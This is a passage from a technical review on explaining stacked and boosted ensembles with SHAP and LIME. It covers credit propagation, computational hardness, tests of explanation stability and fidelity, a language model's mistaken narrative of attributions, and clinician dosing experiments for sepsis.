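The bottom row shows each feature's credit, and the last column shows each base model's credit. Each adds up to 0.24, the difference between this patient's prediction and the average.

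A clinician's chart would normally show only the bottom row, which hides the fact that A raises the prediction in model 1 and lowers it in model 2. The bar would be the same if A's credit were 0.125 in both models. Opposite credits can also cancel. If A's credit were +0.30 in model 1 and −0.70 in model 2, the weighted credits would be +0.21 and −0.21, and the chart would show no bar for A, as if the stack ignored it. Developers could show the whole table instead, but with five base models and 20 features it would have 100 cells.

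A logistic regression, which is a common meta-model, is a weighted sum only in log-odds. Its weights apply to the base models' outputs in whatever form it receives them. If those outputs are probabilities, a developer can't multiply the weights by the log-odds attributions that TreeSHAP usually gives for a boosted base model.

### Passing credit back through the meta-model

Many meta-models are not weighted sums. For these, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, propose explaining the stack one layer at a time, starting with the meta-model and passing its credit back to the patient's features. Their preprint calls the method DeepSHAP. In the published version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (2022), it is G-DeepSHAP, with the G for "generalized". The method compares the patient with one reference patient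 at a time:

1. Run both people through the stack and record every base model's output for each.
2. Explain the meta-model as if the base models' outputs were its features. This divides the difference between the two final predictions among the base models.
3. Divide each base model's credit by the difference between its own two outputs. The result is a rate, the credit per unit of change in that model's output.
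4. Explain each base model in terms of the patient's features, and multiply its attributions by its rate.
5. Add up each feature's credit across the base models.

The software repeats this for the other reference patients and averages the results. For one reference patient, the credit to feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_k \phi_j(f_k)\,\frac{c_k}{f_k(x) - f_k(r)}$$

- $f_k$ is base model $k$, and $f_k(x)$ and $f_k(r)$ are its outputs for the patient $x$ and the reference patient $r$.
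- $\phi_j(f_k)$ is the attribution of feature $j$ in that base model.
- $c_k$ is the credit that base model $k$ receives in the explanation of the meta-model.
- If a base model's two outputs are equal, the denominator is zero, and the method sets the fraction to 0.

In the weighted-sum example, model 1's attributions add up to 0.30 and its credit is 0.21, so its rate is 0.7. This equals its weight, and propagation gives the same table as before.

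Each layer of the stack can have its own explanation method. Chen, Lundberg and Lee use interventional TreeSHAP for trees, an exact formula for linear models, and DeepLIFT for neural networks. DeepLIFT is an older method that similarly passes credit back through a network's layers. The credits add up at every layer of the stack, so one run shows the contributions of both the base models and the features.

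Propagation can also work when nobody has access to the whole stack. Chen, Lundberg and Lee simulated a bank that buys a fraud score and a credit score from other companies and uses them in its own boosted model of loan repayment. Explaining only the bank's model showed that the two scores were very important, which would not help an applicant who doesn't know what they are based on. Propagation traced much of the fraud score's credit to the age of the applicant's oldest account and much of the credit score's to the time since the last missed payment. The companies would have to agree on a set of reference people and exchange credits, but they could keep their models secret. A hospital that feeds a vendor's proprietary deterioration score into its own model would face the same problem.

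The method also ran several orders of magnitude faster on the bank's pipeline than IME and KernelSHAP, two sampling methods that treat the pipeline as a single function. To compare the methods' charts, Chen, Lundberg and Lee took the five features with the longest bars in each, set them to average values, and measured how far the prediction moved. Propagation did about as well as the best of the other methods. This shows that it found influential features, but not that its bars were the right length.

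### Five neural networks and three meta-models

In the preprint, Chen, Lundberg and Lee also tested propagation on health data from NHANES, a US survey that combines interviews, examinations and laboratory tests. They trained five neural networks to predict mortality, then combined the networks' predictions in three ways: a plain average, a logistic regression and a boosted model of 100 small trees. They trained the last two on people who were not in the networks' training data.

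On a further test set, the boosted meta-model did best, followed by the logistic regression, the plain average, and then the individual networks. The average gave all five networks equal weight, while explanations of the logistic regression show that it relied mainly on the third and fifth, the two most accurate, and gave less weight to the first and fourth.

The boosted meta-model was less predictable. A high prediction from the fifth network lowered the final risk estimate, even though that network was one of the best. The meta-model may have used it to correct the other four when their predictions were too high. A negative bar for a base model therefore doesn't mean that model predicted a low risk. A chart of the patient's features alone would not show these effects.

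Chen, Lundberg and Lee then passed the credit back to the survey's features and judged the results similarly reasonable for most of the models. That judgment is an impression, and they did not compare the propagated credits with Shapley values computed directly from the whole stack.

### Where propagation and direct explanation disagree

A small example shows how much the two can differ. One base model outputs A + B, the other outputs A − B, and the meta-model multiplies their outputs. The reference patient has A = B = 0, and the patient whose prediction is being explained has A = B = 1.

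The direct method treats the stack as one function, which simplifies to A² − B². Adding A first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it after B raises the output from −1 to 0, so A's Shapley value is +1. B's is −1 by the same reasoning.

Propagation starts at the meta-model. The base models output 2 and 0 for the patient, and 0 and 0 for the reference patient. The product is 0 for every combination of these outputs, so neither base model gets any credit to pass back, and both features receive 0. A chart of these credits would be blank, while the other chart would have two large opposing bars. Both sets of credits add up to 0, the true difference between the two predictions, so checking the total would not reveal the problem.

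The immediate cause is the zero denominator. The second base model outputs 0 for both people, so the method sets its rate to 0. If B is 0.99 instead of 1, that model's output becomes 0.01, and propagation gives about +1 and −0.98, the same as the direct method. A small change in a measurement can therefore make large bars appear or disappear.

Exact ties should be rare for neural networks but common for a single decision tree, where many patients share a leaf. Averaging over many reference patients reduces the effect, since only tied patients contribute zeros. The preprint's proof that propagation is exact when every model in the series is linear has the same gap. A linear base model that outputs A − B, followed by a meta-model that passes this on unchanged, would also give the example patient a blank chart.

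Propagation can be wrong without any ties. Suppose a base model outputs 2A + B, and the meta-model is a one-question tree that outputs 1 if the base model's output is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. For the same patient, A alone reaches the threshold and B alone does not, so the direct Shapley values are 1 for A and 0 for B. Propagation gives A two-thirds of the credit and B one-third, in proportion to their attributions in the base model. It applies the same rate to all of a base model's features, so it can't account for which of them raised the score to the threshold.

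Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge in the published version that the method is biased and say they accept this in exchange for speed. They suggest using it to debug models or to find patterns that deserve closer study. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be better to let a method with stronger guarantees run to completion, or to use an interpretable model. That warning seems to apply to a risk chart used at the bedside.

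### Treating the whole stack as one function

The direct method changes the patient's features, runs the entire stack and records the final output, so it needs no theory of how credit moves between layers. Pratama and Tseng (2026) used it in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a paper on loan defaults. Their stack consists of four boosted models with 1,650 trees in total, a neural network, and a small second network as the meta-model. They argue that attributions from one base model would not describe the model that makes the decision.

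Pratama and Tseng wrapped all the steps in a single function and explained it with a permutation explainer, which estimates Shapley values by sampling different orders of the features. For each order, the explainer starts with a reference applicant's values, switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in the output. They used 17 features and 200 reference applicants, and explained 100 test cases.

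An exact calculation with this set-up would cover 131,072 groups of features, each with 200 reference applicants, or about 26 million runs of the stack for one person. Sampling one order of the features needs at most 18 groups, from no known features to all 17, or up to 3,600 runs. Ten orders for each of the 100 test cases would take up to 3.6 million runs, and every run uses all five base models and the meta-model. That may be acceptable for an audit but could be too slow for a hospital that wants a new chart whenever a blood result arrives.

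Sampling gives slightly different bars on each run, but sampling more orders makes the estimates more precise. Running the software longer doesn't reduce the bias from propagation.

The direct method also avoids combining base-model outputs that would not occur together. When software explains the meta-model separately, it may combine one base model's output for the patient with another's output for a reference patient. The meta-model could then receive a risk of 80% from one base model and 5% from another, even if the two never differ by more than a few points on the same person. Pratama and Tseng describe their own base models' predictions as strongly correlated. In a direct explanation, every base model scores the same filled-in person, so the meta-model receives outputs that the base models would produce together, even though that person may be implausible.

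Explaining a stack's prediction directly in terms of its input features doesn't show which base models mattered. To learn that, a developer still has to explain the meta-model separately, which involves testing it on implausible combinations of base-model predictions.

Pratama and Tseng's stack was somewhat more accurate than the single models but harder to explain. Its area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, was 0.954, which is 0.014 higher than the best single model's. At the chosen cut-off, however, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults in the test data than a tuned random forest, which TreeSHAP could have explained directly. SHAP and LIME also ranked the stack's features differently.

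### Why there is no fast exact method for every ensemble

TreeSHAP avoids sampling by exploiting the structure of trees. Stacks are one kind of ensemble, and Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, show that no similar shortcut can exist for ensembles in general if some widely held assumptions in computer science are correct. They call a model interpretable if an algorithm can compute its explanations in time that grows only polynomially with the model's size, whether or not a person would understand them.

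"What Makes an Ensemble (Un)Interpretable?" examines several kinds of explanation for ensembles whose base models vote on a yes-or-no answer. One kind is the smallest set of features that would have to change to reverse the answer. Finding this set is easy for a single linear model but intractable for two linear models voting together. Making the base models smaller doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from combining them.

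Shapley values are easy to compute for a single decision tree, but Bassan and colleagues prove that they are intractable for voting ensembles of trees, even when the features are independent, which should make the problem easier. Limiting the number of trees helps in principle, because their algorithms take time proportional to $m^k$ for $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each. With eight leaves per tree, that is 512 steps for three trees but about $10^{90}$ for a hundred. They therefore suggest using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when explanations matter, which is the opposite of how developers usually set up boosting.

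Their appendix extends the results to stacks. If the meta-model is of a type that can act as a majority vote, explaining the stack is at least as hard as explaining a voting ensemble. Linear models, trees and neural networks can all do this.

These findings are compatible with the 0.08 seconds that TreeSHAP took to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees, because TreeSHAP explains the trees' combined numerical output rather than a class. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that interventional Shapley values are tractable for tree ensembles that output a sum or an average, but not for those that output a class. Turning the sum into a yes or no breaks the additivity that TreeSHAP depends on. For classes, the problem remains hard even when the comparison is with a single reference patient.

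A hospital is therefore better off explaining the risk score than the alert it triggers. Marzouk and colleagues also prove that conditional Shapley values are intractable when the reference data is an ordinary dataset, even for a single tree. All the versions of Shapley values they studied are computationally hard for neural networks, so hospitals can't count on a fast exact method for a stack that includes one.

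These worst-case results rule out an algorithm that is fast and exact for every ensemble of a given kind, but exact credit may still be practical to compute for a particular stack. A stack with ten features has only 1,024 possible groups of features, which a computer can work through one by one.

### Which base models improve accuracy

To decide which base models to keep, developers need patients whose outcomes they know. *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021) defines a game in which the players are the models and the goal is a correct classification. Each model's vote is the probability it gave the true outcome, divided by the total number of models. A group of models receives a payoff of 1 if its votes add up to at least a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

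Suppose three models give a patient who later died a risk of death of 90%, 75% and 30%, and the ensemble predicts death if the average exceeds 0.5. Each model contributes a third of its prediction to the average, which gives 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10. A model's Shapley value in this game is the probability that its contribution takes the total over the threshold when the models are added in random order. Models 1 and 2 together reach 0.55, and the total can't exceed 0.5 without both of them, so each gets half the credit and model 3 gets none.

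A second game, called the dual, divides the blame for mistakes. If the same patient had survived, the ensemble would have been wrong, and models 1 and 2 would share the blame equally. Averaging the values over many patients gives each model one score for its part in correct decisions and another for its part in errors.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of models grows, so Rozemberczki and Sarkar developed an approximation called Troupe. They tested it on classifying graphs from Reddit, GitHub and Twitch, not on medical data. The values helped them choose smaller ensembles that stayed accurate, and models designed to sabotage the ensemble received low values. Complex models often contributed heavily to both correct and incorrect decisions, so a high score for correct decisions is no reason to ignore the score for incorrect ones.

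The game is for ensembles that average their models' probabilities, and it doesn't show how well a smaller ensemble would do by itself. Model 1 gave the patient who died a 90% risk and would have been right by itself, but it loses alone in the game because its 90% is still divided by three. For a real stack, it would be more direct to retrain the meta-model on every subset of the base models and use each version's accuracy on new patients as the payoff. Five base models have only 32 subsets, including the empty one.

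A base model's Shapley value does not measure how much accuracy the stack would lose without that model. Two identical base models share their credit equally, so both may look useful, although removing either one would probably reduce accuracy very little. A developer deciding whether to drop a model should compare the stack with and without it.

Propagation is another way to study errors. Chen, Lundberg and Lee treated the error in each prediction as one more step in the series and passed the credit for it back to the features. They tested this on a boosted model of mortality by changing the body weights in some later survey years from kilograms to pounds. Among people who died, the attributions for the error showed that weight was causing mistakes. Among survivors, the fault was hard to see because higher weights lower the model's predicted risk of death, so the wrong values made its predictions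 of survival more confident. In a stack, the same calculation would also show which base models raised or lowered the error.

### Training the meta-model on attributions

Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste (2025), in *XStacking*, use attributions to build the stack instead of to explain it afterwards. They train the base models as usual and compute each one's Shapley values for every case. The meta-model then learns from these attributions instead of the base models' predictions. With five base models and 20 features, it has 100 inputs instead of five. It still receives the predictions indirectly, since each base model's attributions add up to its prediction minus a fixed baseline.

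Garouani and colleagues compared XStacking with ordinary stacking on 29 datasets, using either XGBoost or a support vector machine (SVM) as the meta-model. On the 17 classification datasets, XStacking was at least as accurate as ordinary stacking on 16 with the SVM and on 14 with XGBoost. On the 12 datasets where the task was to predict a number, it did better on 11 with the SVM. The largest gain they mention is on the cpu_small dataset, where the SVM version's mean squared error fell from 22.4 to 11.3.

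These results are good, but they don't show that the attributions themselves produced them. XStacking's meta-model receives a number for every feature from each base model, while an ordinary meta-model receives only one number from each. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary stack whose meta-model also receives the original features.

Garouani and colleagues also describe XStacking as inherently explainable, which is harder to accept. The meta-model is still an SVM or a boosted ensemble, and nobody can read how it combines 100 inputs. Finding out which inputs mattered for a patient would take another post-hoc explanation, and its bars would show attributions of attributions. For example, a bar might credit 0.05 to "the neural network's attribution to lactate" rather than to lactate itself.

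The shock tree from the earlier example shows why. Interventional attribution assigns the same high lactate reading a credit of 0.24 when the patient also has low blood pressure, but only 0.04 when blood pressure is normal. An input labelled "lactate" therefore changes with blood pressure as well as lactate, and the meta-model may be responding to either.

To support the claim, Garouani and colleagues cite a qualitative analysis in which the important features matched what domain experts would expect. That is reassuring, but a chart can match expectations and still misrepresent the model. A linear meta-model would be easier to defend because readers could at least see the weight on each attribution.

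With XStacking, the choice of reference patients can also change a patient's predicted risk, because the meta-model takes the attributions as inputs. In an ordinary stack, that choice affects only the attributions.

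## Computer tests of LIME and SHAP

A program can check many properties of an explanation before any clinician sees it. It can generate the explanation twice, compare two methods on the same patient, or remove the features ranked most important and measure how much the prediction changes. Most of these tests compare SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the features, with LIME, which estimates how steeply the model's output changes near one patient's values.

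### How LIME works

LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line close to a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the procedure:

1. Perturb the case. The software makes several thousand altered copies of the patient's record. In the original version, each copy keeps a random selection of the patient's features and leaves out the rest. Versions for numerical data draw new values using statistics from the training data.
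2. Query the ensemble. The model predicts a risk for every copy.
3. Weight the copies by distance, so that those most like the patient count most.
4. Fit a sparse linear model. A technique called Lasso selects a small number of features, and weighted least squares then finds the line that best matches the ensemble's predictions.
5. Read off the coefficients, which become the bars on the chart.

In symbols, the explanation $\xi(x)$ for patient $x$ is

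$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

- $f$ is the ensemble and $g$ is a candidate from $G$, the set of linear models.
- $z$ is an altered copy, and $z'$ is the simplified form of it that the linear model uses.
- $\pi_x(z)$ is the copy's weight, which the kernel on the right calculates from its distance $D(x,z)$ to the patient. The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
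- $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. It is zero for up to $K$ features and infinite beyond that.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input.

The bars in a LIME chart don't add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to check whether an explanation is complete, and that the limit on the number of features shown might exclude a clinically relevant one. If a chart has five bars, a clinician can't tell whether the sixth feature was negligible or almost as important as the fifth.

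### A threshold and two neighbourhoods

Tree ensembles are built from steps, which a straight line fits badly. Suppose a model outputs 1 when lactate exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, and the patient's lactate is 4. Let the copies have lactate values of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The fitted line depends on the kernel width:

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Slope per unit of lactate | Line's prediction for the patient |
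|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

With a narrow kernel, almost all the weight is on copies with lactate above 2. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so the slope is 0 and the chart has no bar for lactate, the only feature the model uses. With a wide kernel, the copies below the threshold pull the line down on the left and the slope becomes positive. The chart then wrongly implies that a rise from 4 to 5 would increase the risk. Neither chart shows that the threshold is at 2.

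Interventional SHAP would give lactate a credit of 0.5 if half the reference patients were above the threshold. Calculating this credit doesn't require choosing a kernel width, although the result depends on the reference patients.

The standard LIME software partly avoids the problem. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) reports that LIME's default setting divides each continuous feature into quartiles and fits the linear model to indicators of whether a value falls in the same bin as the patient's. Suppose a model outputs 1 when lactate is above 2, half of patients have lactate above 2, and a quarter have lactate above 3. For a patient in the top quarter, the model outputs 1 for everyone in the same bin and for a third of the patients outside it, so the coefficient is 0.67 at any kernel width. But the bar would be labelled "lactate above 3", although the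 model's threshold is 2.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. A large ensemble may be easier to approximate than a single tree, since hundreds of small steps at different cut-offs can add up to something like a slope. LIME can be useful even when it is imprecise. In one of their examples, a text classifier was 94% accurate at telling posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic.

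### Repeat stability

LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can produce different bars. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because it gives distant copies little weight. However, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* argues that the instability makes LIME less suitable for high-stakes decisions, and *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* adds that the problem gets worse when one outcome is much rarer than the other.

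Patel measured how much explanations vary between runs, using a random forest of 200 trees that predicted from 12 features whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people three times with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples groups of features, and five times with LIME. Patel then compared the order of the features between runs using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Age's share of the total attribution typically changed by 0.09 percentage points between KernelSHAP runs and 0.44 points between LIME runs.

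LIME was therefore about five times as noisy, but the three longest bars were usually the same in both runs. This instability is milder than the reviewers' warnings suggest, although a hospital model with hundreds of correlated features could be less stable. TreeSHAP doesn't sample groups of features, so repeated runs with the same reference data give the same bars. Those bars can still be wrong, since a program that attributed every prediction entirely to lactate would also be stable.

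In a stricter test, Patel made a change that should hardly matter, replacing each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before sending the data to the same forest. With three equally wide bands, age's share of the attribution shifted by about 5 percentage points under KernelSHAP, roughly 59 times the change from rerunning the method, and by about 1 point under LIME. Across six ways of banding age, the shift under KernelSHAP always exceeded that method's own noise, while the shift under LIME did so in only two. The forest's predictions were almost as accurate as before.

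This doesn't necessarily make LIME more reliable. SHAP's bars have to add up to the prediction, so any change in the prediction must change the bars, whereas LIME can absorb it in the line's intercept. The order of the features barely changed under either method, so a clinician who wants to know which three mattered most would notice nothing. But the size of an effect, such as "age adds 9 points", depends partly on how someone prepared the data.

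### Agreement between methods

If SHAP and LIME rank a patient's features differently, at least one chart may mislead its reader. Patel cites Krishna and colleagues, who found that explanation methods often give different explanations for the same prediction and that practitioners choose between them by rules of thumb. More recent papers have measured these differences in particular ensembles.

The simplest measure of agreement is top-$k$ overlap, the share of features that appear in both methods' top $k$. It ignores order, so researchers often add a rank correlation. In Pratama and Tseng's stacked model of loan defaults, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's highest-ranked feature, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. Kendall's correlation for the eight shared features was 0.43, which means that the methods ordered 20 of the 28 possible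 pairs the same way and 8 the opposite way. With so few features, a correlation of this size could be due to chance. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the SHAP ranking came from 100 applicants and the LIME ranking from 50.

Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) stacked a random forest and two boosted models to predict diabetes. Their paper, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, reports a correlation of 0.24 between SHAP and LIME across 12 features. High blood pressure ranked first under SHAP and eighth under LIME. But the paper is a weak source. Its introduction gives 0.11 as the highest correlation between any two methods, which contradicts its own results, and one sentence still contains two alternative wordings in brackets.

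Agreement can be much higher. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* compared the methods on models that classify eye movements from electrical signals, using 31 features:

| Model | Spearman correlation between SHAP and LIME |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.81 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.72 |
| Single decision tree | 0.24 |

Agreement was lowest for the single tree, the only one of these models that a person could read directly. One possible reason, suggested by the threshold example, is that a single tree's output changes in a few large steps, while an ensemble's changes in many small ones. The LIME explanations covered only selected cases that the models had classified correctly, so agreement could be lower on the cases they misclassified.

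All these figures compare rankings averaged over many cases, but a bedside chart concerns one patient. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in action*, compared rankings case by case for a random forest on four public healthcare datasets of 520 to 26,284 records each. SHAP and LIME agreed more closely than any other pair of methods tested, though the level of agreement varied between datasets. *Ensemble learning approach with explainable AI for improved heart disease prediction* reports that LIME confirmed SHAP's key features, such as age and glucose, but it checked only representative cases, which can't show how often the methods disagree.

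LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME estimates a slope and SHAP a share of credit. They can also agree and both be misleading, because both usually query the model with artificial records that combine values in implausible ways. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that someone could exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real records but not on the artificial ones, so that neither method reveals the discrimination.

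When the charts conflict, averaging their scores may not help. Pratama and Tseng rescaled and averaged the two sets of scores and concluded that the combined ranking was an artefact of the rescaling. They suggest combining the sets of important features instead, because the methods agreed more on which features mattered than on their order.

### Fidelity to the prediction

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's own output. Qureshi and colleagues define it for one patient as

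$$1 - \bigl|\,P_{\text{model}} - P_{\text{explanation}}\,\bigr|$$

where $P_{\text{model}}$ is the ensemble's predicted probability and $P_{\text{explanation}}$ is the probability rebuilt from the explanation. In the threshold example, the model outputs 1 and the widest kernel's line gives 0.74, so fidelity is 0.74. The narrowest kernel has perfect fidelity and an empty chart.

On the healthcare datasets, TreeSHAP reproduced the forest's predictions exactly, while LIME's explanations used fewer features and had lower fidelity. But SHAP's exact match is guaranteed, because its bars and baseline always add up to the prediction. The path-dependent and interventional bars for the earlier example patient would both score 1 for fidelity, even though they divide the credit differently. Fidelity can therefore reveal a poor LIME fit, but not whether SHAP has credited the right features.

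Patel measured LIME's fit differently, as the share of the variation among the altered copies' predictions that the line explains. The median was 0.545, so the line left almost half the variation around a typical person unexplained. Turning on the default quartile bins raised the median to about 0.62. Banding the ages hardly changed it, even in the condition where LIME's credit to age clearly changed, so an explanation can change while the fit stays about the same.

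### Deletion and insertion

These tests check whether the features at the top of a ranking really drive the prediction. The insertion test starts with every feature unknown, reveals them from the top of the ranking down, and averages the model's output after each step. The deletion test removes features from the top, so the output should fall quickly. Li and colleagues write the two scores as

$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} v(S_k^{+}), \qquad \text{Del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} v(S_k^{-})$$

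where $N$ is the number of features, $S_k^{+}$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked, $S_k^{-}$ contains the $k$ lowest-ranked, and $v$ is the model's average output when only those features are known. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

The patient from the opening example had a predicted risk of 22% with lactate alone, 16% with age alone and 34% with both. Ranking lactate first gives an insertion score of (22 + 34)/2 = 28 and a deletion score of (16 + 34)/2 = 25. Ranking age first swaps the two scores, so ranking lactate first is better by this test.

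Li and colleagues applied the tests to nine public datasets, none of them clinical, with 200 cases from each. The models were single trees and boosted ensembles of five trees. They compared their own method, TreeGrad-Ranker, with Shapley values and nine related ways of averaging marginal contributions. They did not test LIME. For the single trees, TreeGrad-Ranker had clearly better insertion scores and competitive deletion scores. Among the other methods, the one with the best insertion score often didn't have the best deletion score.

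They also prove why Shapley values can do badly here. Picking the $k$ features with the highest Shapley values is the best choice for a particular linear approximation to the model, but not necessarily for the model itself. SHAP's rankings therefore share some of LIME's difficulty with interactions.

TreeGrad-Ranker's success is less surprising given that it directly optimises an objective closely related to the two scores. The tests also require a rule for filling in the missing features. Li and colleagues used the path-dependent rule both to compute the rankings and to score them, so their results can't show whether that rule is right.

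### Recovering a known answer

The most direct test is to generate data from a known formula, train a model on the data and check whether the explanation recovers the formula. But a failure is hard to interpret because the model may have learned something other than the formula, as the linear model did in Lundberg and colleagues' simulation with age and body mass index.

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by writing the model function themselves, as in the threshold example, or by computing the exact Shapley values by brute force. Li and colleagues used brute force for trees trained on advertising-click data, whose 11 features form only 2,048 possible groups. They compared several fast algorithms with the exact values over five cases while varying the depth of the trees.

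TreeProb, a generalisation of Linear TreeShap, had an error of about $10^{-8}$ at a depth of 35, but about 10 at a depth of 65. Attributions for a probability can't exceed 1, so an error of 10 would make a risk chart meaningless. TreeGrad-Shap remained accurate, and the trees in the clinical models described earlier are far shallower than these. This test checks whether software calculates Shapley values correctly, not whether they are what a clinician needs.

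### Turning attributions into words

Developers increasingly use a language model to turn attributions into a short paragraph for people who don't want to read a chart. Pratama and Tseng audited this step for their credit model, but a hospital could build the same system.

The prompt for Phi-2, a small language model that Microsoft released in 2023, contained the predicted risk, the applicant's details, the four largest attributions with their signs, and some general information about important features. It asked for two or three sentences. On average, the four attributions covered 72% of the total, so the prompt omitted more than a quarter of the explanation.

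The audit compared the text with the attributions in three ways:

- Membership: every feature named in the text was among those supplied as drivers of the prediction.
- Direction: the text and the attribution agree on whether the feature raised or lowered the risk.
- Coverage: the text mentions the feature with the largest attribution.

In the audited case, a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the stack predicted a 94% risk of default. The text failed all three checks. It listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and reason for borrowing as reasons for the high risk, but all of these except home ownership status had negative attributions, meaning they lowered the predicted risk. Age was not among the four drivers supplied. The text also omitted the size of the loan, whose attribution of +0.33 was almost three times the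 next largest.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model's prior beliefs about credit overrode the attributions. That could explain why it treated a venture loan as risky, but not why it described a good income as raising the risk. They also blame unstable attribution signs, noting that income had its more common sign in only 53% of the explained cases. This is weak evidence, because even in a simple model where more income always means less risk, income would raise the predicted risk for low earners and lower it for high earners. We should therefore expect a split near half. Rerunning the explanation for the same applicant would be a better test of stability.

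One case isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and larger, more recent language models may do better. The case does show that putting the correct signs in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct paragraph. The software always chose the most likely next word, so it would produce the same wrong text every time. Pratama and Tseng recommend running the three checks automatically and using a fixed template when the text fails. The checks take little computation, but they compare the text only with the attributions, so they would not detect faults in the attributions themselves.

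### Faithful charts and useful charts

Even perfect attributions can leave out what the reader wants to know. In the credit model, a previous default ranked 16th of 17 features because the lender's loan grade already reflected it. A chart that omits the default is accurate about the model, but an applicant could easily conclude from it that the default didn't matter. Similarly, if a hospital model uses an early warning score, its attributions could assign importance to the score and almost none to the blood pressure reading that went into it.

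An explanation can also be faithful to a bad prediction. Pratama and Tseng's stacked ensemble had a calibration error of 0.117, more than twice their limit of 0.05, so its predicted risks often differed from the actual default rates. SHAP values would still add up exactly to those predicted risks.

Qureshi and colleagues state that their benchmark involved no clinicians and was not meant to support clinical decisions. The measures above don't show whether a doctor notices the chart, understands it or already knows the information in it. Surveys and interviews would be needed to find out what clinicians do when two charts conflict. A chart can also correctly attribute 9 points of risk to a patient's age without changing which treatments the doctor can choose from.

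## Experiments on whether explanations move treatment and risk judgements

Researchers test whether an explanation changes treatment by giving clinicians patient records, asking for a dose or a risk estimate, and comparing the answers with and without the explanation. Four such experiments had mixed results. In two, the explanation made little or no difference. In the third, it moved clinicians much further towards the model's advice. In the fourth, clinicians accepted advice more often with an explanation in clinical terms than with SHAP values.

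Three of the four experiments did not use an ensemble, and the abstract of the fourth doesn't identify its model. They are therefore evidence about how clinicians respond in general to advice that comes with an explanation, not about explanations of boosted trees or stacked models.

### Drug doses for sepsis

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Half the doctors had at least 11 years of clinical experience. Each worked through 16 cases, the first four for practice, on a screen that resembled a British hospital record. For each case, they chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. The cases came from real patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care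 admissions in Boston.

There were four conditions:

- Baseline: the patient's record alone.
- Peers: the record and a plot of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.
- AI: the record and the two doses suggested by a model.
- Explained AI: the record, the suggested doses and a list of five important features.

Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each, and the order varied. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare that patient's doses with and without advice.

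The model, AI Clinician, uses reinforcement learning to learn from past treatments and their outcomes which actions tend to end well. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their recorded features and suggests doses for each group. The explanation ranked the features by how close the patient's value was to the group's average and showed the top five.

The list shows in what respects the patient is typical of the group but, unlike SHAP, not which features made the suggested dose high or low. If the group's average temperature is 37°C and its average lactate is 5, then for a patient with a temperature of 37°C and a lactate of 8, temperature would rank above lactate, although the lactate may be the reason the patient needs treatment. The ranking method may explain why several doctors said the listed features didn't seem physiologically plausible.

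The table shows how far the average dose in each condition differed from baseline. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the condition had no effect.

| Condition | Shift in fluid (ml/h) | p-value | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Explained AI | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

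The model's suggestions clearly influenced the doctors, but adding the explanation made almost no difference. The fluid shift was 5 ml/h smaller with the explanation than without it. The reported p-values compare each condition with baseline, not the two AI conditions with each other, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

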